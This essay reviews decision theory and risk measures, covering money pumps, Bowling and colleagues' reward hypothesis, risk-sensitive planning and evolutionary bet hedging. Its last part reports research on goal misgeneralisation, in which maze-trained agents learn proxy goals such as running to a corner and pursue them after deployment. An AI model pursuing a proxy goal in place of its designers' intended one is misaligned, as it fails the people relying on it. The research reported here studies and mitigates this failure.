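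*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) agrees that expected utility excludes reasonable preferences, but objects that Buchak's theory can violate the betweenness axiom. Under this axiom, someone who finds two options equally good must find a random choice between them just as good. With r(p) = p² and equal value for every dollar, a certain $25 and a coin toss for $100 are equally good. If a second coin toss determines which of the two the person gets, the combination is worth only $18.75. It's hard to see why a person should give up a quarter of the value to avoid tossing a coin between options they like equally.

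### Money pumps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't itself show that people who violate the axioms lose anything. As *there are no coherence theorems* points out, the theorem doesn't mention exploitation or dominated strategies, so a defender of the axioms needs a separate argument. Defenders usually turn to the money pump, and critics usually reply that someone who foresaw the later trades would refuse the earlier ones.

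*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore sets a stricter standard. The victim must know all the offers in advance and still pay for something they could have kept for free. A designer who compares agents two at a time by minimax regret can meet this fate, because they prefer Q to P, R to Q and P to R. Suppose the designer owns P and knows that someone will make these offers, stopping as soon as the designer accepts one:

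1. Pay a small fee to keep P.
2. Swap P for R.
3. Swap P for Q.

At the third offer the designer would take Q, which they prefer to P. They therefore see the second offer as a choice between R and Q, and would take R. This makes the first offer a choice between getting R and paying a fee to get P, and they pay the fee. Foresight leads them to pay here, since they could have kept P for free by refusing all three offers.

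*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Someone who takes a guaranteed 7 over a 99.9999 percent chance of 8 will almost always, but not always, end up with less than if they had gambled. *Money pumping* shows more generally that a person with complete, transitive and continuous preferences is immune to a weak form of exploitation if and only if those preferences also satisfy independence.

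In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson examines the argument that anyone who violates the independence axiom can face a series of choices in which they must act against their own preferences. The axiom has several versions, and he finds that they differ in how much they support expected utility and in what the argument must assume to defend them.

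Someone with Allais's preferences might try to reconcile them with the independence axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million feels worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail, so perhaps these are two outcomes with different utilities. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that rejects the axiom, objects that if people can always do this, no pattern of choices could violate independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* limits such redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Choices can then still violate the axiom, but applying it requires a judgment about what a rational person may care about, and regret over a lost million plausibly counts.

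### Plans that change halfway

A fitness function that violates independence can rank two plans one way at the start of a run and the other way later. Suppose a run ends at 0 half the time, before the agent can do anything. The rest of the time the agent may take 20 points or toss a coin for 18 or 28. The designer uses a variance penalty with λ = 0.05. Before the run starts, the plans are worth:

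Take 20: 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5

Toss the coin: 11.5 − 0.05 × 144.75 ≈ 4.3

If the run continues, the choices are worth:

Take 20: 20 − 0 = 20

Toss the coin: 23 − 0.05 × 25 = 21.75

At the start, a score of 0 is still possible, so a higher score after survival increases the variance by widening the gap from 0. Once 0 is no longer possible, the coin toss looks better.

An agent that re-evaluates its choices at each point will plan to take 20 but then toss the coin instead. An agent that foresees this knows that its real prospect is worth 4.3. At the start, it would give up half a point, whatever happened later, for a lock that made the coin toss impossible, because this would raise its prospect to 4.5. But it could have taken the 20 without giving up anything. By the standard in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent is the victim of a money pump, although nobody deceived it.

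The agent can also decide on the better plan at the start and stick to it. Edward McClennen developed this idea, which he called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. *On The Independence Axiom* uses it to answer Peter Hammond's 1988 result that people must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and their choices at each point depend only on what can still happen. The essay drops the second condition. A resolute agent takes the 20 because doing so was part of a plan that also covered the run ending at 0.

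Critics reply that such an agent either acts against its present preference or has changed its preference to fit the plan. A defender can say that the agent's preference was always about the plan as a whole, so it never changed. But then the agent must keep caring about a disaster it knows didn't happen. Whether that is reasonable depends on why it cared. A promise to someone else can still matter after the danger has passed, but a dislike of variance in one's own results is a weaker reason to turn down a better gamble.

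Designers can avoid much of this problem by ranking complete policies once, before the run begins. A policy that takes 20 will then do so even if a new calculation would favor a different choice. The problem returns if the agent uses the same fitness function to make new plans during the run.

*On The Independence Axiom* also makes two less convincing claims. The first is that someone who would receive ten million euros if a coin landed one way can afford to take more risk if it lands the other way. But the person never has the ten million in the case where the risk goes wrong, so it can't cover the loss. The second is that people who maximise long-run growth violate independence. When results multiply, they maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies the axiom. They use a different utility function when results add rather than multiply, but that only shows that the right utility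 function depends on the situation.

### Which aims a summed reward can express

Designers train many artificial agents to maximise the expected sum of their rewards, which are numbers the agents receive at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well described as maximising a sum of this kind. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which conditions make it true.

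Bowling and colleagues start with a person's preferences between gambles over histories, which are complete records of what an agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then reward each step by how much it changes this utility, but calculating the change might require remembering everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues ask when a reward can depend on the latest step alone.

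Their answer is a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose we add the same step t to the beginning of two histories. The difference in utility between them must then be γ(t) times what it was before, where the factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the added step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ such that

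utility(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility(h)

where h is the rest of the history. They also give an efficient method for working out the rewards and discounts from the preferences.

The logarithm of an agent's total score satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. Totals of 1 and 4 differ by two doublings, as do totals of 4 and 16. If we add a first step worth 10 points, the first pair becomes 11 and 14, which differ by about 0.35 doublings, and the second becomes 14 and 26, which differ by about 0.89, so no single factor γ fits both. A designer can fix this by letting the agent observe its running total and rewarding each increase in the logarithm. If steps multiply the agent's resources instead of adding to them, the agent doesn't need to track its total, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Kelly's gambler can therefore treat the logarithm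 of each bet's result as a reward.

Exponential utility passes the test even when points add up. If an agent's utility is 1 − e^(−κ × total) and no step has a negative score, a step worth s points has

reward = 1 − e^(−κs)

discount = e^(−κs)

The agent's caution appears as a discount that grows heavier with every point it scores.

A variance penalty causes more trouble. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty's weight λ is above 2, the best policy is to choose the number it didn't get, so the total is always 1. An agent that doesn't remember the first number can't do this. If its observations include that number, a suitable reward can produce the right policy, but no reward reproduces the whole ranking of gambles by mean and variance, because that ranking violates independence.

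Other aims conflict with a summed reward even when chance plays no part. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments there are tasks that no reward based on the latest experience can express. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and must turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. For both correct policies to earn more than turning left twice, turning right must earn more than turning left in each room, but then turning right twice earns the most. The difficulty disappears if the agent can remember its first turn.

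Memory doesn't help with aims that have no common scale. Bowling and colleagues describe a robot taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer wants the fastest service subject to a limit on expected accidents, those preferences violate both the independence and continuity axioms. The designer may also have no view about how much punctuality a small gain in safety is worth, which is different from finding the two equally good. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function can only represent goals without such gaps in preference.

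A comment on the essay about VNM-agents raises a practical objection, using vase design as an example. A designer cares about a vase's weight, strength, cost, size and beauty. To optimise the vase by computer, people have usually combined these into a weighted sum before seeing any results. But designers often learn which trade-offs they would make only after comparing several good vases, so fixing the weights in advance may rule out the vase they would have liked best.

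### Planning one step at a time

An expected sum is also convenient to calculate. A planner starts with the last decision, works out the best choice in each possible state, and records the state's value. It then moves back one step and, for each choice, adds the expected reward to the average value of the states that may follow. By repeating this, it finds the best policy without comparing every possible policy.

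Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which other measures of the total score a planner can maximise exactly in this way. For runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, they showed that any such measure must have two properties. The first is a form of independence, so that the best choice in one state doesn't depend on what might have happened in another. The second is that adding the same number of points to two gambles never reverses their ranking, so that the best choice doesn't depend on the points already scored.

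Among measures that change smoothly with the distribution of scores, only the expected total, exponential utility and measures that give the same rankings as one of them have both properties. The geometric average of the total fails because A overtakes B when every score rises by 100, so a planner can't choose between them without knowing how many points the agent already has. Conditional value at risk and the variance penalty fail because they violate independence. In the example where the run may end at 0, a planner that works backwards with a variance penalty chooses the coin toss at the last step and ends up with a policy worth 4.3, although one worth 5 was available. Exponential utility with κ = 0.1 ranks the coin toss higher both before the run, by about 5.9 to 5.7, and after survival, by about 21.8 to 20.

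Marthe and colleagues prove that keeping track of the whole distribution of future scores for each state, as some recent algorithms do approximately, doesn't enlarge the set of measures that step-by-step planning can maximise, even when the record is exact. It does help with the easier task of evaluating a policy already chosen. A planner can calculate the variance of such a policy's score exactly by tracking only the mean and the mean square. Conditional value at risk generally needs an approximation, whose error grows at most with the square of the number of steps. In their test on a chain of 70 steps, the error followed the predicted pattern.

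Discounting narrows the choice further, because exponential utility no longer works with a fixed κ when later points count for less. A planner can still use it by changing κ at every step, but the best action in a state may then depend on how many steps have passed.

For other measures, a planner can add the running total to its description of each state. It can then maximise other utilities of the total and, with some extra work, conditional value at risk, but this takes much more computation. If a run has 100 steps, each worth a whole number of points from 0 to 10, there are 1,001 possible totals, so the planner may have to consider up to 1,001 versions of every state. If the points can take any value, the number of possible totals has no such limit and the planner usually has to approximate.

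## What natural selection rewards

Natural selection ranks agents although nobody has chosen a fitness function for it. Organisms that leave more descendants become more common, so we can ask which average of their offspring numbers predicts the winner. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, notes that biologists have argued over whether it is the arithmetic or the geometric average. The answer depends mainly on whether bad luck strikes the members of a lineage together or separately. (A lineage here is an ancestor and all the descendants that inherit its type.)

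### Shared risk and individual risk

Suppose A, B and C in the table are three types of organism that live for one year and reproduce asexually, so offspring have the same type as their parent. Each score is the number of offspring an individual leaves. With shared risk, all individuals experience the same environment in a given year, as in a drought. With individual risk, each individual meets its own environment, as when some seeds land on rock and others on soil.

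A lineage's size multiplies by its average number of offspring every year. Under individual risk, about a quarter of a large lineage meets each environment every year, so this average stays close to the expected score. In a lineage of 10,000, A's yearly average typically differs from 21.25 by only about 0.25. Under shared risk, the average can be anything from 1 to 64, because every member of the lineage gets the same score. Over four years in which each environment occurs once under shared risk, the lineages grow by these factors:

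| | Shared risk | Individual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4,096 | About 203,900 |
| Agent B | 16,384 | About 50,600 |
| Agent C | 2,401 | 2,401 |

B ends up four times as large as A when the risk is shared, and A ends up about four times as large as B when the risk is individual. No real population can grow this fast for long, but crowding doesn't change the ratios between the types if it kills the same share of each. Over many years, the geometric average therefore predicts the winner under shared risk, just as it describes a gambler's long-run growth in the compounding coin game. The expected score predicts the winner under individual risk.

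In both cases, an individual of type A has an equal chance of leaving 1, 4, 16 or 64 offspring. Which type selection favours depends on these odds and on what happens to the rest of the individual's lineage at the same time.

### Three ways to state the result

Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find three main versions of this result in the literature. One describes the best type as having logarithmic utility for shared risk and linear utility for individual risk. When both kinds of risk are present, this means averaging over individual luck within each kind of year, taking the logarithm, and then averaging over the years:

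long-run growth = E[ log E[ offspring | year ] ]

The nesting is the same as in the average Marklund and colleagues use for AI systems, but with a logarithm between the two steps. Because of the logarithm, it matters whether bad luck affects one individual or the whole population in a given year.

Another version uses relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number in the population that year. Suppose half the population is A and half is B. Under shared risk, the population averages are 2.5, 6, 16 and 48 in the four environments, so the expected relative fitnesses are

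A: (1/2.5 + 4/6 + 16/16 + 64/48) / 4 = 0.85

B: (4/2.5 + 8/6 + 16/16 + 32/48) / 4 = 1.15

A has its 64 offspring in a year when everyone has many, so each of them is a small part of the next generation. Under individual risk, the population average is 18.125 every year, and relative fitness is 1.17 for A and 0.83 for B. Using relative fitness partly reconciles the two sides of the dispute, because selection then favours the higher expected score, but that score depends on how everyone else does.

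The third version trades off the mean and variance of a type's yearly average. It uses the approximation to the geometric average from the section on variance, so it is less general than the other two and ranks A and C in the wrong order.

All three versions leave out interactions between relatives. Grafen starts from the Price equation, in which the change in the average of an inherited trait equals the trait's covariance with relative fitness. An individual that increases its own fitness by harming its siblings, who probably carry the same genes, may make those genes rarer, so the equation does not imply that selection makes individuals act to maximise their own relative fitness. Grafen's formal result therefore excludes social behaviour. It also excludes cases where a type's success depends on how common it is.

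### Hedging within a lineage

Biologists call a trait bet hedging if it lowers the average number of offspring in return for less variation. An organism can hedge by avoiding risk, or by having several kinds of offspring that suit different conditions. Investing half in A and half in F, which has A's scores in reverse, raised the geometric average from 8 to about 18. An organism that has several kinds of offspring benefits in the same way.

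In Heller and Nehama's example, each individual can have 1 offspring for certain or take a shared risk that gives 4 offspring in good years and an average of 0.25 in bad ones. Good and bad years are equally likely. If everyone makes the same choice, the long-run growth factor is 1, whichever choice it is. If half take the risk, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good years and by 0.625 in bad ones. The geometric average of these factors is 1.25, so the population grows by 25 percent per generation in the long run.

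Parents get this benefit only if they produce both kinds of offspring in every generation. If risk-takers had only risk-taking offspring and cautious individuals had only cautious ones, each group would have a long-run growth factor of 1, and the whole population would do no better.

Heller and Nehama also work out how many individuals should take a shared risk. No one should take it if the expected number of offspring is no higher than the safe number, and everyone should if the harmonic mean (the power mean with power −1) is at least as high as the safe number. Between these limits, the population grows fastest when some take the risk and others don't. The best lineage therefore contains individuals with different attitudes to risk, from those who rank shared risks by the expected score to those who rank them by the harmonic mean. Ranking by the geometric average is best only if every member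 of the lineage must have the same attitude.

Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, gives an example with two specialists and a mixed type. A quarter of the mixed type's offspring are dry specialists and the rest are wet specialists. Wet and dry conditions are equally likely, and the numbers of offspring are shares of the highest possible number:

| | Dry | Wet | Mean | Variance between years if weather is shared | Mean minus half the variance |
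|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry specialist | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.051 | 0.750 |
| Wet specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.780 |
| Mixed type | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.794 | 0.009 | 0.789 |

If each individual has its own weather, natural selection favors the wet specialist because it has the highest mean fitness. If everyone has the same weather each year, selection favors the mixed type, because its slightly lower mean reduces long-run growth less than the wet specialist's higher variance does.

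### Small populations

Individual risk doesn't average out completely when a population is small. In 1974 the geneticist John Gillespie showed that selection then favours the type with the higher value of

fitness = μ − σ²/N

where μ is the mean number of offspring (close to 1), σ² is the variance between individuals in the same generation, and N is the population size. The penalty arises because types compete for shares of the population. When a type has a lucky generation, it also raises the total, so its share rises by less than it would fall after an equally unlucky generation. In a large population, one individual's luck hardly affects the total, and the penalty almost disappears.

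Suppose one type has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 1.01 and a variance of 3. Selection favours the first type in a population of 100, where their fitnesses are 0.99 and 0.98, but favours the second in a population of 1,000, where they are 0.999 and 1.007. The two types are equally fit in a population of 200. Shpak's *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* reaches the same general conclusion, that larger populations favour a type with both a higher mean and a higher variance.

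*Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations* (Lehmann and Balloux, 2007) suggests that biologists largely ignored this result because they generally believed that natural populations are large. But a large population may consist of many small local groups, which is the case the paper studies. Also, as a population grows, the influence of pure chance on which type takes over shrinks at the same rate as the penalty. If two types differ only in variance, the steadier one therefore has the same chance of taking over from a given starting share, whatever the population size.

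Schreiber combines both kinds of risk in one formula:

fitness = μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Here σ² is the variance across all individuals and years, and ρ is the correlation between the offspring numbers of two randomly chosen individuals of the same type in the same generation. When ρ is 0, all the risk is individual and the formula is the same as Gillespie's for small populations. When ρ is 1, all the risk is shared, and the penalty is half the variance for any population size.

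In the wet and dry example, which type wins depends on how correlated the weather is between individuals. In a population of 500, the mixed type wins if this correlation is above about 0.40. In a population of 10, the threshold calculated from the formula is about 0.52. Wet specialists' offspring numbers are as correlated as the weather, but the correlation for the mixed type never rises above about 0.2 because its members respond differently to the same weather.

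The geometric average also doesn't measure the risk that a small lineage will die out. Suppose that each year a lineage of 100 individuals is equally likely to multiply by 4 or by 0.26. Its geometric average is about 1.02, higher than that of a lineage that always multiplies by 1.01. But there is roughly a 90 percent chance that it will shrink below one individual at some point, so it will probably die out despite its higher average. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* reports that the variance of the logarithmic growth rate has a large effect on survival. It also cites a finding by Weissman and colleagues that, in populations of about 100, the type with the lower geometric average can be more likely to take over when the averages differ by about 0.01.

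### Seeds that wait

The classic example of bet hedging is an annual plant whose seeds don't all germinate in the first year. Suppose each seed that germinates leaves 10 new seeds in good years and none in bad years, and the two are equally likely. A seed that stays in the soil has a 90 percent chance of lasting until the next year. If a share g of the seeds germinates every year, the number of seeds multiplies by

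good year: 10g + 0.9(1 − g)

bad year: 0.9(1 − g)

If every seed germinates, the expected growth factor is 5, the highest possible, but the first bad year destroys the lineage. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when about 45 percent of seeds germinate. Its growth factor is then about 5.0 in a good year and 0.49 in a bad year, with a geometric average of 1.57.

Now suppose that a germinating seed leaves 9.5 seeds in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. The expected number is still 5, but the lineage grows fastest if every seed germinates. This agrees with Heller and Nehama's rule, because the harmonic mean of 9.5 and 0.5 is 0.95, which is higher than the 0.9 that a seed gets by waiting. The theory therefore predicts that plants whose success varies more from year to year germinate less.

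The ecologist D. Lawrence Venable tested this prediction with 22 years of data on ten species of desert annuals on Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. He measured each species' reproductive success each year by multiplying the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce by the number of seeds per survivor. Species whose success varied more had lower average germination rates, as predicted. The Desert Laboratory there attributes the variation in success to rainfall during the growing season. The species whose success varied most were more sensitive to this rainfall.

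Venable considered this a definitive test. It measures variation over two decades in the plants' natural environment, whereas earlier researchers lacked long-term data. But it compares only ten species, which may differ in other ways that affect germination, such as how long their seeds survive in the soil.

A field study of two desert evening primroses, one annual and one perennial, examined more directly what plants gain and lose when their seeds stay dormant. The researchers used four years of data on plants and three on seeds to simulate population growth with and without a store of dormant seeds. The data covered an exceptionally dry year, when reproduction failed in the sampled areas, and a wet year, when plants reproduced in four of the five populations. Dormant seeds lowered both the variance in growth and the growth rate in an average environment, but raised long-term growth, most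 clearly in the annual. This is the pattern expected from bet hedging, but the simulations depend on how often such dry years occur, which two contrasting years can't establish.

Bacteria provide examples that researchers can study in the laboratory. A starving *Sinorhizobium meliloti* cell can divide into two daughters, one with a small store of carbon and energy and one with a large store. The daughter with the small store is suited to short periods of starvation, while the other can survive more than a year without food.

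### Intolerance of zeros

A lineage that leaves no offspring in one generation can't recover, however well it would have done later. If all members of a type share the risk, any chance of leaving no offspring therefore gives the type a long-run growth factor of 0. It is much less serious when only some individuals leave no offspring. An oak can lose almost all its acorns every year as long as a few survive.

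An animal's yearly chances of survival also multiply over its life. Suppose an animal has a 99 percent chance of surviving each of nine years and a 10 percent chance of surviving the tenth. Its average yearly chance is about 90 percent, but its chance of surviving all ten years is only about 9 percent. An animal with an 80 percent chance every year has a slightly better chance of surviving all ten, about 11 percent. Biologists have used this kind of sensitivity to near-zero values to explain why some animals regularly produce smaller clutches than the most productive size, and why some delay reproduction or spread it over several seasons.

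Herders in the arid north of Kenya face a similar problem. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even after accounting for the many goats that die in droughts. But herders favour mixed herds, and increase the proportion of camels once they are wealthy enough. A household with a mixed herd made up mostly of camels has nearly a 70 percent chance of surviving long term, compared with 0.4 percent for one that keeps only goats.

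Michael Price and James Holland Jones used the herders to introduce a model of how selection might produce such caution. An organism can't observe its long-run fitness, because selection works over many generations and it often meets situations its ancestors never faced. It has to rely on what it can learn in one lifetime. Price and Jones assume that it judges a choice by the average survival or number of offspring the choice produces.

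They then calculate growth for a population with several age groups. If only the fertility of one age group varies between years, and not by too much, the long-run growth rate is approximately

growth ≈ log λ − (k² × variance) / (2λ²)

where λ is the yearly growth factor if fertility always stayed at its average, and k is how much λ changes when that group's fertility rises by one unit. The second term is never positive, so an organism that looks only at average fertility overvalues risky choices. Price and Jones suggest that selection corrects the error by making the organism pessimistic about probabilities. Their formula for this is the one that Buchak uses, with a risk function r(p) that gives each improvement no more weight than its probability.

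The model gives a good reason for caution, but a weaker reason for using the pessimistic formula to express it. If a shared coin toss gives 1 or 4 offspring, the geometric average is 2, and the formula gives the same answer when r(½) is one third. If the toss gives 1 or 100, the geometric average is 10, so r(½) must be one eleventh. No single risk function fits both gambles, but the logarithm fits both exactly. Price and Jones acknowledge that the best degree of pessimism depends on which gambles an organism encounters, and claim only that some pessimism is better than none.

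Experiments with people also fit the model imperfectly. People in them often give too much weight to small chances of a large prize, which is optimism rather than pessimism. Price and Jones reply that it is hard in such experiments to separate a person's probability weights from the curvature of their utility function.

### Decision rules in competition

Selection might also act on whole decision rules, so that organisms using one rule replace those using another. Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, simulated this with randomly generated games for two players. Each player chose one of 2 to 15 actions, and the payoffs were whole numbers from 0 to either 50 or 100. Instead of a single probability for each action the opponent might take, the players had a set of two, three or seven probability distributions. The simulations compared four rules:

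- Expected utility: average the distributions with equal weights and choose the action with the highest expected payoff.
- Maximin: choose the action whose lowest expected payoff, over all the distributions, is highest.
- Linear regret: measure each action against the best reply to whatever the opponent does, average this regret under each distribution, and choose the action whose largest average is smallest.
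- Nonlinear regret: measure each action's expected payoff against that of the best single action under the same distribution, and choose the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The two regret rules can disagree. In an example from Galeazzi and Galeazzi, a bag contains seven red marbles, one blue marble and two that may be either colour. A winning bet on blue pays 3, and a winning bet on red pays 1. Linear regret compares each bet with always guessing the colour correctly. Its largest value is 0.9 for both bets, so the player is indifferent. Nonlinear regret compares the bets only with each other. Betting on red is at most 0.2 worse, while betting on blue can be 0.6 worse, so the player bets on red.

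For each combination of settings, Galeazzi and Galeazzi ran ten simulations of 10,000 games. Expected utility usually came first in games with five or more actions. Its lead was statistically significant in games with at least seven actions when players had three distributions, and in games with at least five actions when they had seven distributions. The lead was never significant when they had two distributions. Linear regret often came first in games with two actions, but its lead over expected utility was not significant.

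Maximin always did worse than expected utility, but with many actions and seven distributions it sometimes did better than nonlinear regret. The differences were often small. In one simulation with three actions, the average payoffs against players who minimised linear regret were 32.36 for expected utility, 32.23 for each regret rule and 31.79 for maximin.

Galeazzi and Galeazzi also simulated decisions without an opponent, in which the environment was drawn from a probability distribution the player didn't know. When the true distribution lay within the range covered by the player's set, expected utility did best in almost every setting, and nonlinear regret came second. With two actions and two distributions, these two rules tied. When the true distribution lay outside that range, the results resembled those of the games, and linear regret regained its small advantage in simple problems.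 Linear regret therefore probably succeeded in the games because players had wrong beliefs about their opponents.

These results depend on how the simulations measure success. Galeazzi and Galeazzi average each rule's payoffs over thousands of games, which favors a rule that aims for the highest average, provided its probabilities are roughly right. A payoff of 0 doesn't end a lineage, and a bad year doesn't reduce everything that comes later. The simulations therefore represent individual risk in a large population much better than shared risk. They also don't test the geometric average as a rule.

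The comparison also assumes random payoffs and distributions, so no environment is designed to exploit a particular player. All players in a game have the same beliefs, which makes the comparison fair but means a rule can't gain by leading its users to collect better information. Players don't reason about what a sensible opponent would do, so they may expect an opponent to choose an action that is worse than another in every case.

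A rule's success can also depend on which other rules are common. In one of Galeazzi and Galeazzi's illustrations, a safe action always yields 1, while a risky action yields 3 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise. Someone who considers the opponent's two actions equally likely and maximises expected utility takes the risk, while someone who follows maximin plays safe. Two risk-takers get 3 each, but a lone risk-taker in a population of maximin players gets 0 every time, while the others get 1.

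### Success and rationality

Galeazzi and Galeazzi call a rule "rational" only in an ecological sense, meaning that it helps an individual survive and thrive. Philosophers usually mean something else, such as choosing well given one's own aims and beliefs. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a type, which need not be any individual's aim. A person who decides not to have children to do work they value isn't mistaken about how to get what they want.

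What is good for a lineage can also be bad for its members. In the germination example, a seed leaves five seeds on average if it germinates and 0.9 if it waits. Selection still favours plants that make some of their seeds wait, because those seeds protect the lineage against a bad year. The waiting seeds would be choosing rationally only if they cared about the lineage more than about their own offspring.

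The difference between shared and individual risk raises the same problem for people. Suppose two people can each choose agent A's gamble or agent B's, and each cares only about their own score. The first person will get the same result as everyone else who chooses the same gamble, while in the second person's case everyone's results are independent. Selection would favour B in the first case and A in the second, but the two people face identical odds, and what happens to strangers gives neither a reason to choose differently.

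The success of linear regret shows that beliefs matter as well. It did slightly better than expected utility only in simple problems where the players' beliefs were wrong. Galeazzi and Galeazzi point out that a person could justify the rule this way only if they thought their own beliefs were bad, in which case they might do better to revise their beliefs before choosing.

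## What happens when artificial agents are trained or tested on each measure

Engineers can choose the measure on which they train an agent, but training usually stops at an agent that does nearly as well as the best possible one. An agent that nearly maximises its expected score can behave very differently from one that nearly minimises its largest regret.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this difference in agents that may learn the wrong goal. One of its examples is a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the corner-running mouse still navigates the maze expertly but ends up in an empty corner, a failure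 researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

### Nearly perfect agents with the wrong goal

The model has a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. In most training environments, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal. The rest are revealing environments, where some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls more than C points short of the best possible score on the true goal. Let α be the share of revealing environments in training, and β their share after deployment.

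Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training finds a policy whose expected score is within ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, this policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, with

expected score on the true goal < best possible expected score − βC

A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in ordinary training environments and at most one point in each revealing one, so its expected loss in training is at most α, the fraction of training environments that are revealing. If 1 percent of the training mazes are revealing and training stops once the expected score is within 0.02 of the maximum, a mouse that ignores the cheese meets that threshold, because its expected loss is at most 0.01.

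Limiting the largest regret rules this out. In the model, the agent can observe which environment it is in, so a perfect policy would have no regret anywhere. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every environment, and its average regret can't exceed ε however common the revealing environments become after deployment. Conversely, only such policies stay within ε of the best under every possible distribution of the same environments.

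The comparison is uneven because the same ε is a much stricter standard for the largest regret than for the expected score. A policy whose expected score is within ε of the maximum can have a regret as high as ε/p in an environment of probability p. Training on the expected score would give the same protection if it came close enough to the maximum, but for a maze that appears once in a million runs, ε would have to be below one millionth. The result about expected scores also proves only that a misguided agent can meet the standard, not that training will produce one.

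Both results assume that the designer can train the agent in the revealing environments and that the reward is correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Training that seeks out high regret could then make things worse by concentrating on the cases where the designer made a mistake.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated mazes on a 13 × 13 grid, with three tasks:

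- In the corner task, the mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner during training.
- In the dish task, the cheese usually sits on a dish during training, but the two are apart in revealing mazes.
- In the key task, the mouse earns points for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes usually have three keys and ten chests, while revealing mazes have ten keys and three chests. A mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time there collecting more than it can use.

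Domain randomisation draws new mazes from a fixed distribution and so trains for the expected score. The regret-based methods add an adversary, a program that stores 4,096 mazes, keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is highest, and trains the agent on them. A more advanced adversary also makes slightly altered copies of the stored mazes. Estimating regret requires the best possible score in each maze. Some versions calculate it exactly, while others use the highest score the agent has achieved in that maze.

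In the corner and key tasks, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal unless about 10 percent of the training mazes were revealing. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1 percent. The most advanced adversary, with exact regret, performed well in all three tasks at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000, because it found the rare revealing mazes and filled its store with copies.

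The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time, but training domain randomisation for longer didn't bring it up to their level. In the dish task with 0.1 percent revealing mazes, domain randomisation gradually learned the right goal after more than 200 million steps. But with fewer revealing mazes, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

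Besides the choice of measure, the design of the mouse's observations contributed to failure in the dish task. The researchers had included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the wrong goal easier to learn. When they included each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly reliable with few revealing mazes.

### Where regret training failed

Each regret-based method produced agents with the wrong goal when the share of revealing mazes fell below some threshold. If training started with no revealing mazes, an adversary that could only select mazes, or copy them without moving the cheese out of the corner, couldn't introduce any. When the adversary could move the cheese anywhere, training succeeded even from a starting share of zero. The designer therefore has to let the adversary vary the right feature of the environment, but doesn't need to foresee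 which wrong goal the agent might learn.

Estimated regret showed a different weakness on the key task, where the most advanced adversary using it did worse than domain randomisation. An agent seldom gets a high score by luck in a maze with only three chests, so the adversary underestimated the best possible score. If that score is 3 and the agent has never scored more than 1, the estimated regret for a score of 1 is 0, although the true regret is 2. The adversary then discards the mazes from which the agent has most to learn.

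Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. The better methods produced agents that succeeded in more positions, but some of these agents still failed in others. The guarantee applies only if an agent's largest regret is small, and those agents had not met that condition.

### Why maximin training produced no capable agents

The same methods become maximin training if the adversary looks for the mazes with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner and key tasks. The agents failed in both ordinary and revealing mazes.

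Under maximin training, the adversary found mazes that the mouse could not solve. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 percent of the randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner, but such mazes made up about 80 percent of the adversary's store in most versions of the corner task, and around half or more in all of them. The mouse scores 0 in these mazes whatever it does, so it can't learn from them which actions are better.

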